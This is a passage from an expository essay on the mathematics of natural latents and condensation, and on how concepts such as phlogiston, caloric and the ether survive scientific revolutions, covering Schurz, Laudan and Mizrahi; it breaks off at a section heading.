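The theorem proves that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it does not limit how hard that function is to compute. Suppose Bob's latent is a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and Alice's latent is the last digit of the smaller prime. Bob's number determines Alice's digit, so the conditional entropy of her digit given his number is zero. But no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the digit in a reasonable time.

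Wentworth and Lorell claim only "translatability in principle" and note that people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Chan and colleagues had criticised the earlier theorems for ignoring how a mind encodes its abstractions, and Wentworth agreed completely.

There is an informal argument that observers will represent natural latents directly. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator determines it. An observer that must pass its knowledge of X₁ through a narrow channel before predicting X₂ therefore has a reason to send only the natural latent. The natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, in the sense that it determines every other redundant variable, so an observer that must cope with losing some of its inputs also has a reason to track it.

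This fixes the concept and also makes a stronger observer more likely to use it. But the saving matters most when capacity is scarce. An observer with plenty of capacity may keep the natural latent mixed with other information, and one with too little will have to drop part of the latent.

### Condensation

Many concepts form hierarchies, which a single latent can't represent. Sam Eisenstat's theory *Condensation*, published in 2025, deals with models that have many latents. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains it using an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps answer. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching label. The aim is to minimise the amount of text fetched.

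Suppose the questions are about fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Each subject needs 10 pages of its own, and both need the same 5 pages on differential equations.

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 25 | 25 |
| A notebook for each subject, each with its own copy of the shared pages | 15 | 30 |
| A separate notebook for the shared pages | 15 | 25 |

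Only the last arrangement is best in both cases, and it treats differential equations as a concept of their own.

In Eisenstat's mathematical version, the questions are variables, the notebooks are latents and the number of pages is entropy. The number of pages needed to answer a set of questions can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A *perfect condensation* achieves this minimum for every set of questions. Suppose two observers each have a perfect condensation of the same variables, and each bundles a given latent with all the more widely shared latents above it in the hierarchy. Eisenstat proved that each observer's bundle is a function of the other's corresponding bundle. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

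A perfect condensation also requires redundancy, meaning that each latent can be determined from any one of the variables it contributes to. Gillen and Chiang illustrate an approximate case with 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. A good condensation has latents for the shape that all the clusters share, the centre of each group and the centre of each cluster. This works fairly well because a single point gives a reasonable estimate of its cluster's centre.

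A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can be just as accurate, but it is a bad condensation because describing one late point requires all the points before it. Good prediction is therefore not enough for Eisenstat's guarantee, which also requires observers to organise their knowledge so that they can answer small questions efficiently. *Condensation and relevance* (2026), a follow-up by Demski, calls this property "local relevance".

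Some data can't be stored so that we can answer every question by reading the fewest possible bits. Suppose we store the first weather station's report in a shared notebook, and record in a second notebook whether the other station disagreed. We must read 1 bit to answer a question about the first station and 1.47 bits to answer one about both, which are the lowest possible amounts. But we must also read 1.47 bits to answer a question about the second station alone, even though its report contains only 1 bit. If we store the second station's report instead, questions about the first station require the extra 0.47 bits.

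Demski points out that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible even approximately. He also doubts that condensation is a good model of thinking, because it ignores how much computation is needed and its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. Someone also has to choose the questions first, so two observers who care about different things may have no common starting point.

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, relaxes the requirement that a single observation reveal each latent. For example, many dice might have unknown biases, with each observation being the sum of one roll from each of two dice. No single sum reveals a die's bias, but a large enough collection of sums does. If different latents affect clearly different sets of observations, he expects the latents of two good models to match one to one. Without that separation, he still expects a small set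 of one model's latents to determine each latent in the other. He sketches the reasons but does not give full proofs.

A random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random, shows why the weaker result matters. One observer may summarise the walk by the walker's position halfway through, then a quarter and three quarters of the way, and so on, while another chooses different times. Their latents don't correspond one to one, but a few of the first observer's nearly determine each of the second's. Visual scenes are harder because an observer can recover a tree's overall position without its branches only if the tree is much larger than each branch, and in many scenes objects don't separate so neatly by size. Eisenstat also leaves open the case of a magnet near its critical temperature, which has similar patterns at every scale.

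*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that a nearly minimal cost of fetching notebooks implies all of these weaker requirements except a limit on size. The converse holds only if the observations reveal the latents more reliably than the weaker requirements specify.

### Do ordinary human concepts qualify?

Whether everyday concepts such as "tree" meet the conditions of these theorems is an empirical question. As indirect evidence, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. That suggests people divide up the world in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence about observers with different senses or goals.

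A reader of an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell worried that the approach is circular, because it starts from concepts people already have, such as dogs, and looks for mathematics that fits them. The reader contrasted this with thermodynamics, which began with observations about heat and later arrived at entropy. Temperature is therefore a better test than "dog", since physicists adopted it for reasons that didn't depend on the theory of natural latents.

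Chan and colleagues also complained that the earlier theorems applied only to infinite systems, that some of the main claims lacked proofs, and that there had been no major experiments in over three years. Wentworth largely accepted the first two points. On experiments, he replied that he had run some simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly, not to produce results that would convince others. The 2025 theorem addresses the complaint about infinite systems, because it applies to finite data and gives explicit errors. The 2026 work on condensation described here is also mathematical, so it doesn't fill the experimental gap. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on these questions.

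An experiment would have to measure redundancy for an actual concept, and the result would depend on how the experimenter divided the data. If a tree stands on the left of a photograph, the right half may contain no sign of it, in which case "there is a tree here" is not redundant between the halves. Two photographs of the same garden taken a week apart would probably both show the tree, so the concept comes much closer to meeting the redundancy condition between them.

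## Historical case studies: phlogiston, caloric and the ether

Chemists and physicists once used phlogiston to explain fire, caloric to explain heat and the ether to explain light. Nobody now believes in these substances, but each belonged to a theory that made successful predictions. They are therefore good cases for studying how much of a successful concept survives after scientists decide that it refers to nothing.

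### Phlogiston

The German chemists Johann Becher and Georg Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. On their view, anything that can burn contains phlogiston, which it gives off as it burns. The theory also covered *calcination*, in which a metal heated in air turns into a dull powder, then called a *calx* and now called an oxide. According to the theory, a metal was a calx combined with phlogiston, and heating the metal drove the phlogiston off. Charcoal leaves little ash when it burns, so it had to be rich in phlogiston. This explained why heating a calx with charcoal turns it back into metal. The theory also explained why metals look more like one another than their ores do, since all metals contained phlogiston.

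In 1783 the English chemist Joseph Priestley used phlogiston theory to predict that heating a calx in "inflammable air", the gas we call hydrogen, would produce metal. He expected this because he believed at the time that the gas was phlogiston. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, describes how Priestley tested the prediction by focusing sunlight on lead calx through a large lens. The calx absorbed the gas and turned into lead.

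The best-known difficulty for the theory was weight. If a metal loses phlogiston during calcination, the calx should weigh less than the metal, but 100 grams of tin produce about 127 grams of calx. A few chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Most accepted the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier's finding that the metal absorbs something from the air, and added that it gives off phlogiston at the same time. Lavoisier thought the release of phlogiston was an unnecessary addition. He argued that the metal combines with a gas, which he named oxygen, and that phlogiston doesn't exist.

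Lavoisier also reinterpreted Priestley's experiment, arguing that the lead calx had contained oxygen, which combined with the inflammable air to form water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so he hadn't noticed the water it produced. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found it.

But Henry Cavendish, another English chemist, showed in 1784 that a phlogiston theory could explain this too. He proposed that inflammable air is water with phlogiston added, and that oxygen is water with phlogiston removed. If W stands for water, φ for phlogiston and C for what remains of a metal without its phlogiston, calcination becomes

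(C + φ) + (W − φ) = C + W.

Cavendish argued that a metal gains weight during calcination because it gains water. He thought it would be very difficult to decide by experiment between the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's, and he kept phlogiston.

Lavoisier's theory also had problems. He thought all acids contain oxygen, whose name means "acid-generator", but hydrochloric acid has none. He thought the heat of a fire comes out of oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without the gas because its oxygen is already in a solid. Chang finds it difficult to say which theory fitted the evidence better at the time. He also disputes the usual story that chemists converted quickly and almost unanimously. Some never gave up phlogiston, and others accepted Lavoisier's theory only in part. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, wrote that the French system of chemistry "already totters on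 its base".

Even so, phlogiston never made a major comeback. Chang argues that this was because chemists were gradually starting to treat substances as combinations of building blocks, which they could track by weight. Phlogiston came from an older kind of chemistry, in which a *principle* gives its characteristic property to whatever contains it. Once chemists had stopped looking for principles, the errors in Lavoisier's theory gave them no reason to bring phlogiston back.

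### What "dephlogisticated air" referred to

Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without its phlogiston. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that the phrase sometimes referred to oxygen and sometimes to nothing. When Priestley used it to mean whatever is left after phlogiston is removed from air, it referred to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. But he had also made oxygen by heating a red calx of mercury, and when he reported that breathing dephlogisticated air made his chest feel light, he was referring to the gas he had inhaled.

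Kitcher called the various ways in which speakers fix a term's reference its *reference potential*. On Field's account of "mass", a single use could be indeterminate between two quantities. Kitcher thought instead that we can usually tell what a particular use referred to by asking what the speaker mainly intended, but that the answer changes from one use to another. This is plausible for a report about a gas in a jar, but harder to apply to the claim that dephlogisticated air supports combustion because it readily absorbs phlogiston, since that claim relies on both the sample and the description.

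If Kitcher is right, a dictionary that gives one modern equivalent for each old term will sometimes be wrong. Translating "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen" would still give the correct label for Priestley's jars.

### From phlogiston transfer to electron transfer

The closest modern counterpart of the phlogiston theory is the theory of oxidation and reduction. In the modern sense, a substance is *oxidised* when it gives up electrons, at least partly, to another substance, and *reduced* when it gains them. The other substance needn't be oxygen; sodium is also oxidised when it burns in chlorine. In *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, the philosophers Schurz and Votsis (2014) write the same reactions in the terms of both theories. The table gives simplified versions.

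| Process | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Calcination | metal (calx + phlogiston) → calx + phlogiston, which the air takes up | metal + oxygen → metal oxide |
| Dissolving a metal in acid | metal (calx + phlogiston) + acid → salt + phlogiston | metal + acid → salt + hydrogen |
| Heating a calx with coal | calx + coal (ash + phlogiston) → metal + ash | metal oxide + carbon → metal + carbon oxides |
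| Heating a calx in inflammable air | calx + phlogiston → metal | metal oxide + hydrogen → metal + water |

Lavoisier's oxygen theory mostly reversed the phlogiston theory's division of substances into simple and compound. Phlogiston theorists thought that metals and coal were compounds, and that calxes, acids and water were simple. Lavoisier thought the opposite in each case. The journalist Ball describes phlogiston as a mirror image of the oxygen theory. A complete reversal would lose no information, since we could recover the old labels by swapping the two. But both sides counted salts as compounds. If we treat metals, coal, calxes, acids, water and salts as six equally likely cases, our uncertainty about the old label is 1 bit before we know Lavoisier's label and 0.54 bits after.

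Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, uses a theorem to identify which of the old concepts should have a counterpart. Suppose an old theory explains the results of several kinds of test by a hidden property φ. For each test, a sample that someone puts into circumstances Aᵢ has φ if and only if it gives the result Rᵢ. The theory can then use the result of one test to predict the result of another. For instance, if heating a metal in air produces a calx, the metal should also form a salt in acid. The theorem requires three further conditions:

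- both theories can describe the tests and their results in shared terms
- the successor makes the same predictions from one test to another, using its own theoretical description of the sample
- neither theory implies, from a sample's hidden nature alone, which test someone will perform

The successor must then contain a property φ* such that, in these tests, a sample has φ if and only if it has φ*, because the successor must also connect one test with another, and whatever it uses to do so has the same relation to the results as φ did. This resembles Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem, in which a concept that each part of the data determines must be recoverable from anything that accounts for the dependence between the parts.

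Schurz's theorem doesn't apply if a hidden property explains only one kind of result. His example is Aristotle's physics, which had a separate cause for each kind of motion. He therefore sees no way to match these causes with concepts in Newton's physics.

Phlogiston theorists used *richness in phlogiston* to connect several tests. Schurz matches this property with electropositivity, the tendency to give up electrons, and *dephlogistication* with the donation of electrons. He finds no counterpart for phlogiston itself, because the tests never established what it was. In his terms, the theory was right about the *outer structure* of dephlogistication, meaning its relation to observable reactions, but wrong about its *inner structure*, which it took to be the departure of a special substance.

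The match is not perfect even for metals. Copper forms a calx when heated in air, but it doesn't release hydrogen from dilute hydrochloric acid. Someone who simply divided metals into those rich in phlogiston and those not would therefore make a false prediction about copper. The match is better if richness in phlogiston comes in degrees, as electropositivity does.

Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, similarly argues that the phlogiston theory partly captured the world's causal structure, and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring. Doppelt (2012), in *Does Structural Realism Provide the Best Explanation of the Predictive Success*, objects that such accounts rely on the truth of modern chemistry, which explains the old theory's success better than any appeal to structure. The objection is serious for anyone using the case to show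 that science discovers only structure, but it doesn't affect recoverability, because we are asking what modern chemistry allows us to recover.

Chemists have proposed several counterparts for phlogiston, each of which fits some of what phlogiston theorists said. Priestley identified it with hydrogen. Habashi (2006), in *Polemic history phlogiston theory electron chem equation gibbs energy*, compares it to electrons, in reply to a chemist who had identified it with a form of chemical potential, a measure of how readily a substance reacts. But electrons are in all ordinary matter, including calxes, so simply having them doesn't make something combustible.

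### Kuhn loss

When chemists gave up phlogiston, they lost their explanation of why metals are alike. Lavoisier treated the metals as separate elements and did not explain what they had in common. Philosophers call this kind of loss *Kuhn loss*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, questions that were vitally important to the old tradition may disappear after a revolution, at least for a time, or no longer count as scientific. Physicists answered the question about metals in the twentieth century. Metals are shiny and conduct electricity because some of their electrons are free to move through the whole solid.

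Another loss concerned light and energy. The Scottish geologist James Hutton held that plants use sunlight to produce phlogiston, and that this phlogiston is why wood and coal burn. The SHiPS Resource Center, an educational site on the history of science, quotes his friend Joseph Black, who had adopted the French theory but complained that it "takes almost no notice of light". The historian Douglas Allchin found that many individual chemists responded by using both concepts for a time, oxygen to account for weights and phlogiston for what we would call energy.

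In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Chang argued that chemists should have kept both the phlogiston and oxygen theories. According to Kusch's *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015), Chang used the case to support the view that science progresses better when a field maintains several incommensurable systems. Chemistry did lose something when it abandoned phlogiston, but it is much less certain that keeping it would have led chemists to the electron or the conservation of energy any sooner. By the late eighteenth century, several prominent phlogiston theorists had identified phlogiston with hydrogen, which would have led them in a different direction.

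### Caloric

Lavoisier kept invisible substances in his chemistry. His list of elements included light and *caloric*, a weightless fluid of heat, and he thought oxygen gas released caloric when something burned. Boantza and Gal cite James St John, a supporter of Lavoisier's theory, who wrote in 1788 that phlogiston, caloric and fire were just different names for the matter of heat.

Caloric particles supposedly repelled one another and were attracted to ordinary matter. This explained why heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones and why most things expand when heated, since adding caloric pushes their parts further apart. It also helped explain Black's discovery, around 1760, that heating melting ice doesn't raise its temperature until all the ice has melted. Black concluded that the heat becomes *latent*, meaning it no longer affects a thermometer. Melting a kilogram of ice takes as much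 heat as warming a kilogram of water by about 80°C. In the caloric theory, the total amount of heat stays the same, and freezing the water releases the latent heat again.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton's formula was

speed = √(p/ρ),

where p is the air's pressure and ρ its density. At 0°C this gives about 280 metres per second, but sound actually travels at about 331. Newton had in effect assumed that the air's temperature stays constant as a sound wave passes. Laplace reasoned that each compression squeezes some latent caloric out into a form that warms the air, and that the wave passes too quickly for the warmth to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the sound travels faster. His formula was

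speed = √(γp/ρ),

where γ is the heat needed to warm the air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air γ is about 1.4, which raises the calculated speed by 18 per cent and gives 331 metres per second.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot used caloric in 1824 to find a limit on the efficiency of engines. He compared a steam engine to a water wheel. In his account, caloric produces work as it falls from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, and none of it is used up. Carnot considered an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to raise caloric from cold to hot. If another engine got more work from the same fall of caloric, part of that work could run the ideal engine backwards and return all the caloric to the boiler. The remaining work would come from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. He concluded that no engine can be more efficient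 than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures.

The caloric theory failed because heat is not conserved. The physicist Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, reported in 1798 that boring a cannon with a blunt tool seemed to produce heat without limit, which is hard to explain if the metal contains a fixed stock of caloric. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work produces a given amount of heat and got roughly the same value by several methods. Physicists came to treat heat as a transfer of energy.

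Most of the laws survived this change. Schurz and Votsis point out that the explanations of expansion have the same form in both theories: more caloric, or more molecular motion, produces more outward pressure and a larger volume. Latent heat also survived, and now corresponds mainly to the energy that loosens the bonds between molecules, which increases their potential energy without raising the temperature. Laplace's formula needed no change, though physicists now say that the air in a sound wave warms because compressing it does work on its molecules.

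Carnot's limit survived too, but his account of the engine did not. Suppose a reversible engine takes 100 joules of heat from boiling water at 373 kelvin and releases heat into ice water at 273 kelvin. About 27 joules become work and 73 reach the ice water, whereas Carnot believed that all the heat reached the cold end. Heat divided by temperature is the same at both ends, about 0.27 joules per kelvin. Rudolf Clausius later named this quantity *entropy*. Caloric therefore corresponds partly to energy and partly to entropy. It resembles energy in a calorimeter, where heat passes between bodies and little work is done, and it resembles entropy in a reversible engine.

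The "total heat in a body", however, has no exact counterpart. We can bring a gas to the same temperature and pressure by heating it or by compressing it. Its final energy is the same in both cases, but the amount of heat we added is different, so we can't work out how much heat went into the gas even if we know everything about its present state.

### Whether caloric did any of the work

In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed the caloric theory among the successful theories whose central terms referred to nothing. Psillos (1994) replied in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* that the theory's successes did not depend on heat being a substance. He discussed the laws of how bodies exchange heat (calorimetry), the laws for gases that change volume without exchanging heat, and Carnot's theory of engines. All of these were approximately true, he wrote,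 and physicists can derive them from modern thermodynamics.

Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replied that beliefs about the properties of material caloric that later physicists rejected were central to those successes. For example, Laplace explained that air gets hotter when compressed because latent caloric is squeezed out of it.

Psillos has the better case about what Laplace's *formula* requires. To derive it, we need to know that compression heats the air, that the heat has no time to escape, and how large γ is. Experiments can establish all of this without showing what heat consists of. But Chang has a strong point about how the scientists arrived at the formula, since the idea of caloric suggested why the temperature of the air mattered.

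Caloric was a premise of Carnot's proof. *Age of Invention Counting Caloric*, an essay on the history of heat engines, suggests that Carnot may have reached many of his conclusions *because* he thought of heat as matter. If heat can turn into work, his argument no longer shows that a better engine would create work from nothing, because the work could come from heat drawn out of the cold condenser. Around 1850, Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, therefore had to recover Carnot's conclusion by different reasoning, which required a new principle. In Clausius's version, heat can't pass from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes as well.

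Part of the dispute is about what the scientists believed. According to Cañas, it depends on how one interprets what Black and Lavoisier wrote about whether heat is material. If they were already cautious about claiming that it is, as Psillos says, their work relied less on that claim. But scientists can be cautious about a claim and still use it. Chang notes that caloric takes up the first chapter of Lavoisier's textbook, and thinks Lavoisier's doubts about it were a conventional gesture.

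According to *A Critique of Localized Realism* (2022), Kitcher, Psillos and the philosopher John Worrall divide successful theories into the parts that produced their success and the parts that did not. The paper criticises this strategy. Carnot's proof shows a difficulty with it, because the part that produced his success was false, even though the proof's conclusion survived.

### Fresnel's equations

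Between about 1815 and the mid-1820s, the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel developed a theory of light as waves in the *ether*, a medium thought to fill space, much as sound consists of waves in air. Experiments on polarised light persuaded him that the vibrations are at right angles to the direction of travel. An ordinary fluid can't carry such waves through its interior, so the ether had to resist changes of shape, as a solid does, yet let planets pass through it freely.

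Fresnel's wave theory made surprising predictions. Siméon Poisson, who favoured the rival view that light consists of particles, pointed out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. He thought this was absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. Fresnel also calculated how two reflections inside a suitably cut block of glass would change the polarisation of light, and experiments confirmed this.

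His best-known equations give the strength of the light that a transparent surface reflects and refracts. A ray arrives at angle i and continues through the glass at angle r, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. The table shows each wave's amplitude, or maximum vibration, as a fraction of the incoming wave's. The signs depend on convention.

| Direction of vibration | Reflected | Refracted |
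|---|---|---|
| Parallel to the surface | −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) | 2 sin r cos i / sin(i + r) |
| In the plane that contains the rays | −tan(i − r) / tan(i + r) | 2 sin r cos i / [sin(i + r) cos(i − r)] |

If the incoming light has an amplitude of 1, the fraction of its energy that the surface reflects is the square of the reflected amplitude. When light hits ordinary glass at 45 degrees, the angle of refraction, r, is about 28 degrees. The glass reflects about 9 per cent of the light that vibrates parallel to its surface, but less than 1 per cent of the light that vibrates in the plane of the incoming and reflected rays. At about 56 degrees it reflects none of the light that vibrates in that plane.

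We can derive the first row from three assumptions. Let the incoming amplitude be 1, the reflected amplitude R and the refracted amplitude T. First, the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together, so

1 + R = T.

Second, no energy is lost. Third, the ether is denser in glass than in air but equally stiff, which determines how much energy a wave of a given amplitude carries. The second and third assumptions together give

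(1 − R²) sin r cos i = T² sin i cos r.

If we replace T with 1 + R and divide both sides by 1 + R, we get

(1 − R) sin r cos i = (1 + R) sin i cos r,

and solving for R gives −sin(i − r)/sin(i + r). The second row follows in much the same way, except that only the part of the motion parallel to the surface has to match on the two sides.

### From the ether to the electromagnetic field

In the 1860s the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell concluded that light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields. All four of Fresnel's equations follow from his theory for ordinary transparent materials. Schurz matches the speed at which Fresnel's ether vibrates with the strength of the electromagnetic field. Given that match, each assumption in the derivation has a counterpart:

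| Fresnel's ether | Maxwell's theory |
|---|---|
| Motion parallel to the surface is the same on both sides | The electric field parallel to the surface is the same on both sides |
| The waves lose no energy at the surface | The same |
| The ether is equally stiff in both materials | Both materials respond equally to magnetic fields |
| The ether is denser in glass | Glass responds more strongly to electric fields |

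According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld derived a slightly modified version of Fresnel's sine and tangent laws from Maxwell's equations, and Schaffner treated this derivation as a model case of a corrected theory. The modification matters when the two materials respond differently to magnetic fields. For air and glass, the difference is only about one part in a hundred thousand.

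The mechanical assumptions did not survive, and they had already caused problems within the old theory. If the ether were a solid, its motion perpendicular to the surface would also have to match on both sides. Fresnel left out this condition. His equations for the second direction of vibration imply that the perpendicular motion just inside the glass is only about 44 per cent of the motion just outside, so the ether would repeatedly pull apart or overlap at the surface. When the English mathematician George Green applied the full theory of elastic solids in the 1830s, he recovered Fresnel's sine law but not the tangent law. Maxwell's theory allows the same jump, because charges in the glass partly cancel the electric field perpendicular to the surface, making it weaker inside.

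Worrall describes the continuity from Fresnel to Maxwell as one "of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*). In a case study of the same change, Saatsi (2005) proposes instead that we should believe in the properties that produced a theory's success. Quite different things can share such a property. The derivation fits this view well, because any wave that meets the conditions at the surface and carries energy in the right proportion will obey Fresnel's equations, whether in a solid or in a field.

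Maxwell kept the ether as the medium that carries electric and magnetic fields. If it existed, the Earth should be moving through it. In 1887 the American scientists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light along two perpendicular paths. As they turned their instrument, the Earth's orbital speed should have shifted the pattern of bright bands by about 0.4 of the distance between neighbouring bands. Any shift they saw was less than a twentieth of that.

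The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained the failure to detect motion through the ether by proposing that bodies contract as they move through it. In 1905 Albert Einstein instead assumed that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and he called an ether at rest superfluous. Lorentz's mature theory made the same predictions, so the experiments did not refute every version of the ether. Physicists dropped the ether because nothing they could measure depended on it, but they kept Maxwell's equations for empty space unchanged.

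### Comparing the cases

The three theories differ in how precisely we can recover them. Fresnel's equations survived in full, apart from a correction too small to matter for ordinary glass. Most of the quantitative laws of caloric theory survived, but physicists had to replace the assumption that heat is conserved. From the phlogiston theory, chemists kept a classification of reactions, which groups burning with calcination and identifies the reverse process, and some rough predictions about which substances will react.

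| Old theory | What survived | Nearest counterpart | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | links between calcination, the dissolving of metals and their reversal | transfer of electrons | one substance that all combustible things contain and release |
| Caloric | latent heat, Laplace's formula, Carnot's limit | energy, or entropy in a reversible engine | a conserved amount of heat in each body |
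| Ether | Fresnel's four equations | the electromagnetic field | a solid medium with its own state of rest |

Scientists abandoned phlogiston, caloric and the ether, but chemists still need the distinction between losing and gaining phlogiston, which they now call oxidation and reduction. The modern concept of oxidation is closer in one respect to the idea of losing phlogiston than Lavoisier's concept was, because it includes reactions without oxygen.

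An old concept may also correspond to several new ones. Under Schurz's theorem, these counterparts must agree in the situations where the old theory succeeded but may differ elsewhere. His example is Newton's mass, whose counterparts are rest mass and relativistic mass. Caloric's counterparts, energy and entropy, differ under more ordinary conditions, such as in a steam engine, which is one reason "caloric" has no single translation.

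The philosophers who drew up these correspondences already knew both theories and could look for whatever matched, whereas a chemist in 1780 had no later theory to compare with. Schurz's condition is useful because scientists can check part of it in advance, by asking whether several independent kinds of test all depend on a concept. Richness in phlogiston would have met this condition better than any claim about what phlogiston was. Schurz applies the same reasoning to current physics and is confident that protons exist, because they explain a huge variety of measurements. He is much less certain that each proton consists of three quarks, because physicists can't measure a quark in isolation.

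## The historical record as a whole: how often concepts are dropped and what survives

Philosophers often cite phlogiston, caloric and the ether because scientists abandoned them so completely, which means we can't use these three cases to estimate how often successful concepts are dropped. Critics in Paris were already declaring science bankrupt in the 1890s because its theories didn't last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts Leo Tolstoy's 1893 prediction that later generations would regard some of the science of his day much as his own regarded medieval scholasticism.

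### Laudan's list

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used the history of science to argue against *scientific realism*, roughly the view that successful theories are approximately true and that their central terms refer to real things. He listed twelve once-successful theories whose central terms are now thought to refer to nothing. The list includes phlogiston, caloric, two kinds of ether, the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of early medicine and the vital forces of physiology. He guessed, without counting, that for every highly successful theory whose terms we still accept, one could find half a dozen whose terms we don't. That would mean a survival rate of about one in seven.

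Philosophers call the resulting argument the *pessimistic induction*:

1. Many past theories were successful although, according to our best current theories, their central terms refer to nothing.
2. Our current theories are not different in kind from those.
3. So scientists will probably come to reject some of the central terms of our current theories too.

A second argument in the same paper requires only a few cases. Fresnel's theory of light assumed an ether, which doesn't exist, yet it correctly predicted the bright spot in a disc's shadow. A theory can therefore make surprising and successful predictions even if one of its central terms refers to nothing. This conclusion is hard to deny, unless we decide that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

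The pessimistic induction can look self-defeating, because it relies on current theories to show that older ones were wrong and then casts doubt on the current ones. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* sets out a version that avoids this by assuming that current theories are true and deriving the opposite. The difficulty hardly matters for our purposes, because whether modern chemists can recover the idea of losing phlogiston doesn't depend on whether modern chemistry is true.

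Counting refuted theories is also different from counting lost concepts. Laudan points out that geologists before the 1960s had successful theories in which continents never moved sideways. Geologists gave up those theories but kept the concept of a continent. Laudan also uses a strict standard for recovery: an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new one gives a value to every variable in the old. Ether physics fails this standard because relativity gives no value for the density of the ether, even though Fresnel's equations survive. Much less is lost if we consider each variable separately.

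### Alternatives nobody had thought of

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed another version of the argument, about the limits of scientists' imagination. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of, which works well only if the right theory is among the candidates. Stanford argued that it repeatedly was not, and that later scientists accepted theories that the earlier evidence would have supported just as well but that nobody had yet thought of.

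Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin suggested that each part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parents' features to their offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and children might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

Unlike Laudan's argument, this one gives a reason to expect further changes even in fields that have long been stable. It is less of a threat to concepts that connect several kinds of test, because Schurz's theorem, which we used for phlogiston, applies to any successor that meets its conditions, including one nobody has thought of. Such a theory might describe the world in completely unfamiliar terms, but it would still need some counterpart for richness in phlogiston.

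### Sampling dictionaries

Laudan chose his own examples, so they are not a random sample. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, tried to draw one. He searched the Oxford dictionaries of physics and chemistry and a companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and picked 40 with a random number generator. He judged that scientists still accept 32 of the things these entries describe, such as electrons and enzymes, and have abandoned three: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis. The other five, including superstrings and the multiverse, are in dispute.

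In a sample of 40, a true abandonment rate of 15 per cent could easily appear as 7.5 per cent by chance. The choice of books is a bigger problem, because dictionaries of chemistry mostly cover terms that chemists use now and omit many forgotten hypotheses. The entries also overlap. "Ion", "ion pair", "counterions" and "radical ion" count as four successes, though chemists would probably drop all four if they ever gave up ions.

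Even a complete dictionary would overstate how often concepts survive, because most of its entries would be recent. Suppose scientists accepted 100 theoretical concepts in 1800 and have since dropped 90 of them, and have added another 900 since 1950 without dropping any. The dictionary would list 910 accepted concepts and 90 abandoned ones. In a random sample of entries, about 91 per cent would have survived, although only 10 per cent of the concepts from 1800 did. To estimate survival, we would have to sample concepts from books published in 1800 and follow each one forward.

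Mizrahi also took random samples of 50 search results from recent journal articles that used words such as "posit". He found 32 current posits in the life sciences and 42 in physics, and compared these with the twelve on Laudan's list. But Laudan never claimed that his list was complete, and biologists writing in the past few decades had little reason to posit vital forces. In Mizrahi's word counts, more than half of the physics publications in one large database have contained "field" each year since 1995, but a word can stay in use after the concept it named is dropped, as "planet" did.

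The opposite bias affects Laudan's list, since philosophers remember dramatic failures. Averages across all theories can also mislead. If one field has replaced its theory 20 times and nine others have never changed theirs, scientists have discarded 20 of the 30 theories held in these fields. But nine of the ten current theories belong to fields with no history of failure. Marc Lange called the mistake of judging current theories by such an average the *turnover fallacy*. Fahrbach (2009) observes in *How the growth of science ends theory change* that Laudan's cases do at least come from many disciplines.

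### The growth of science

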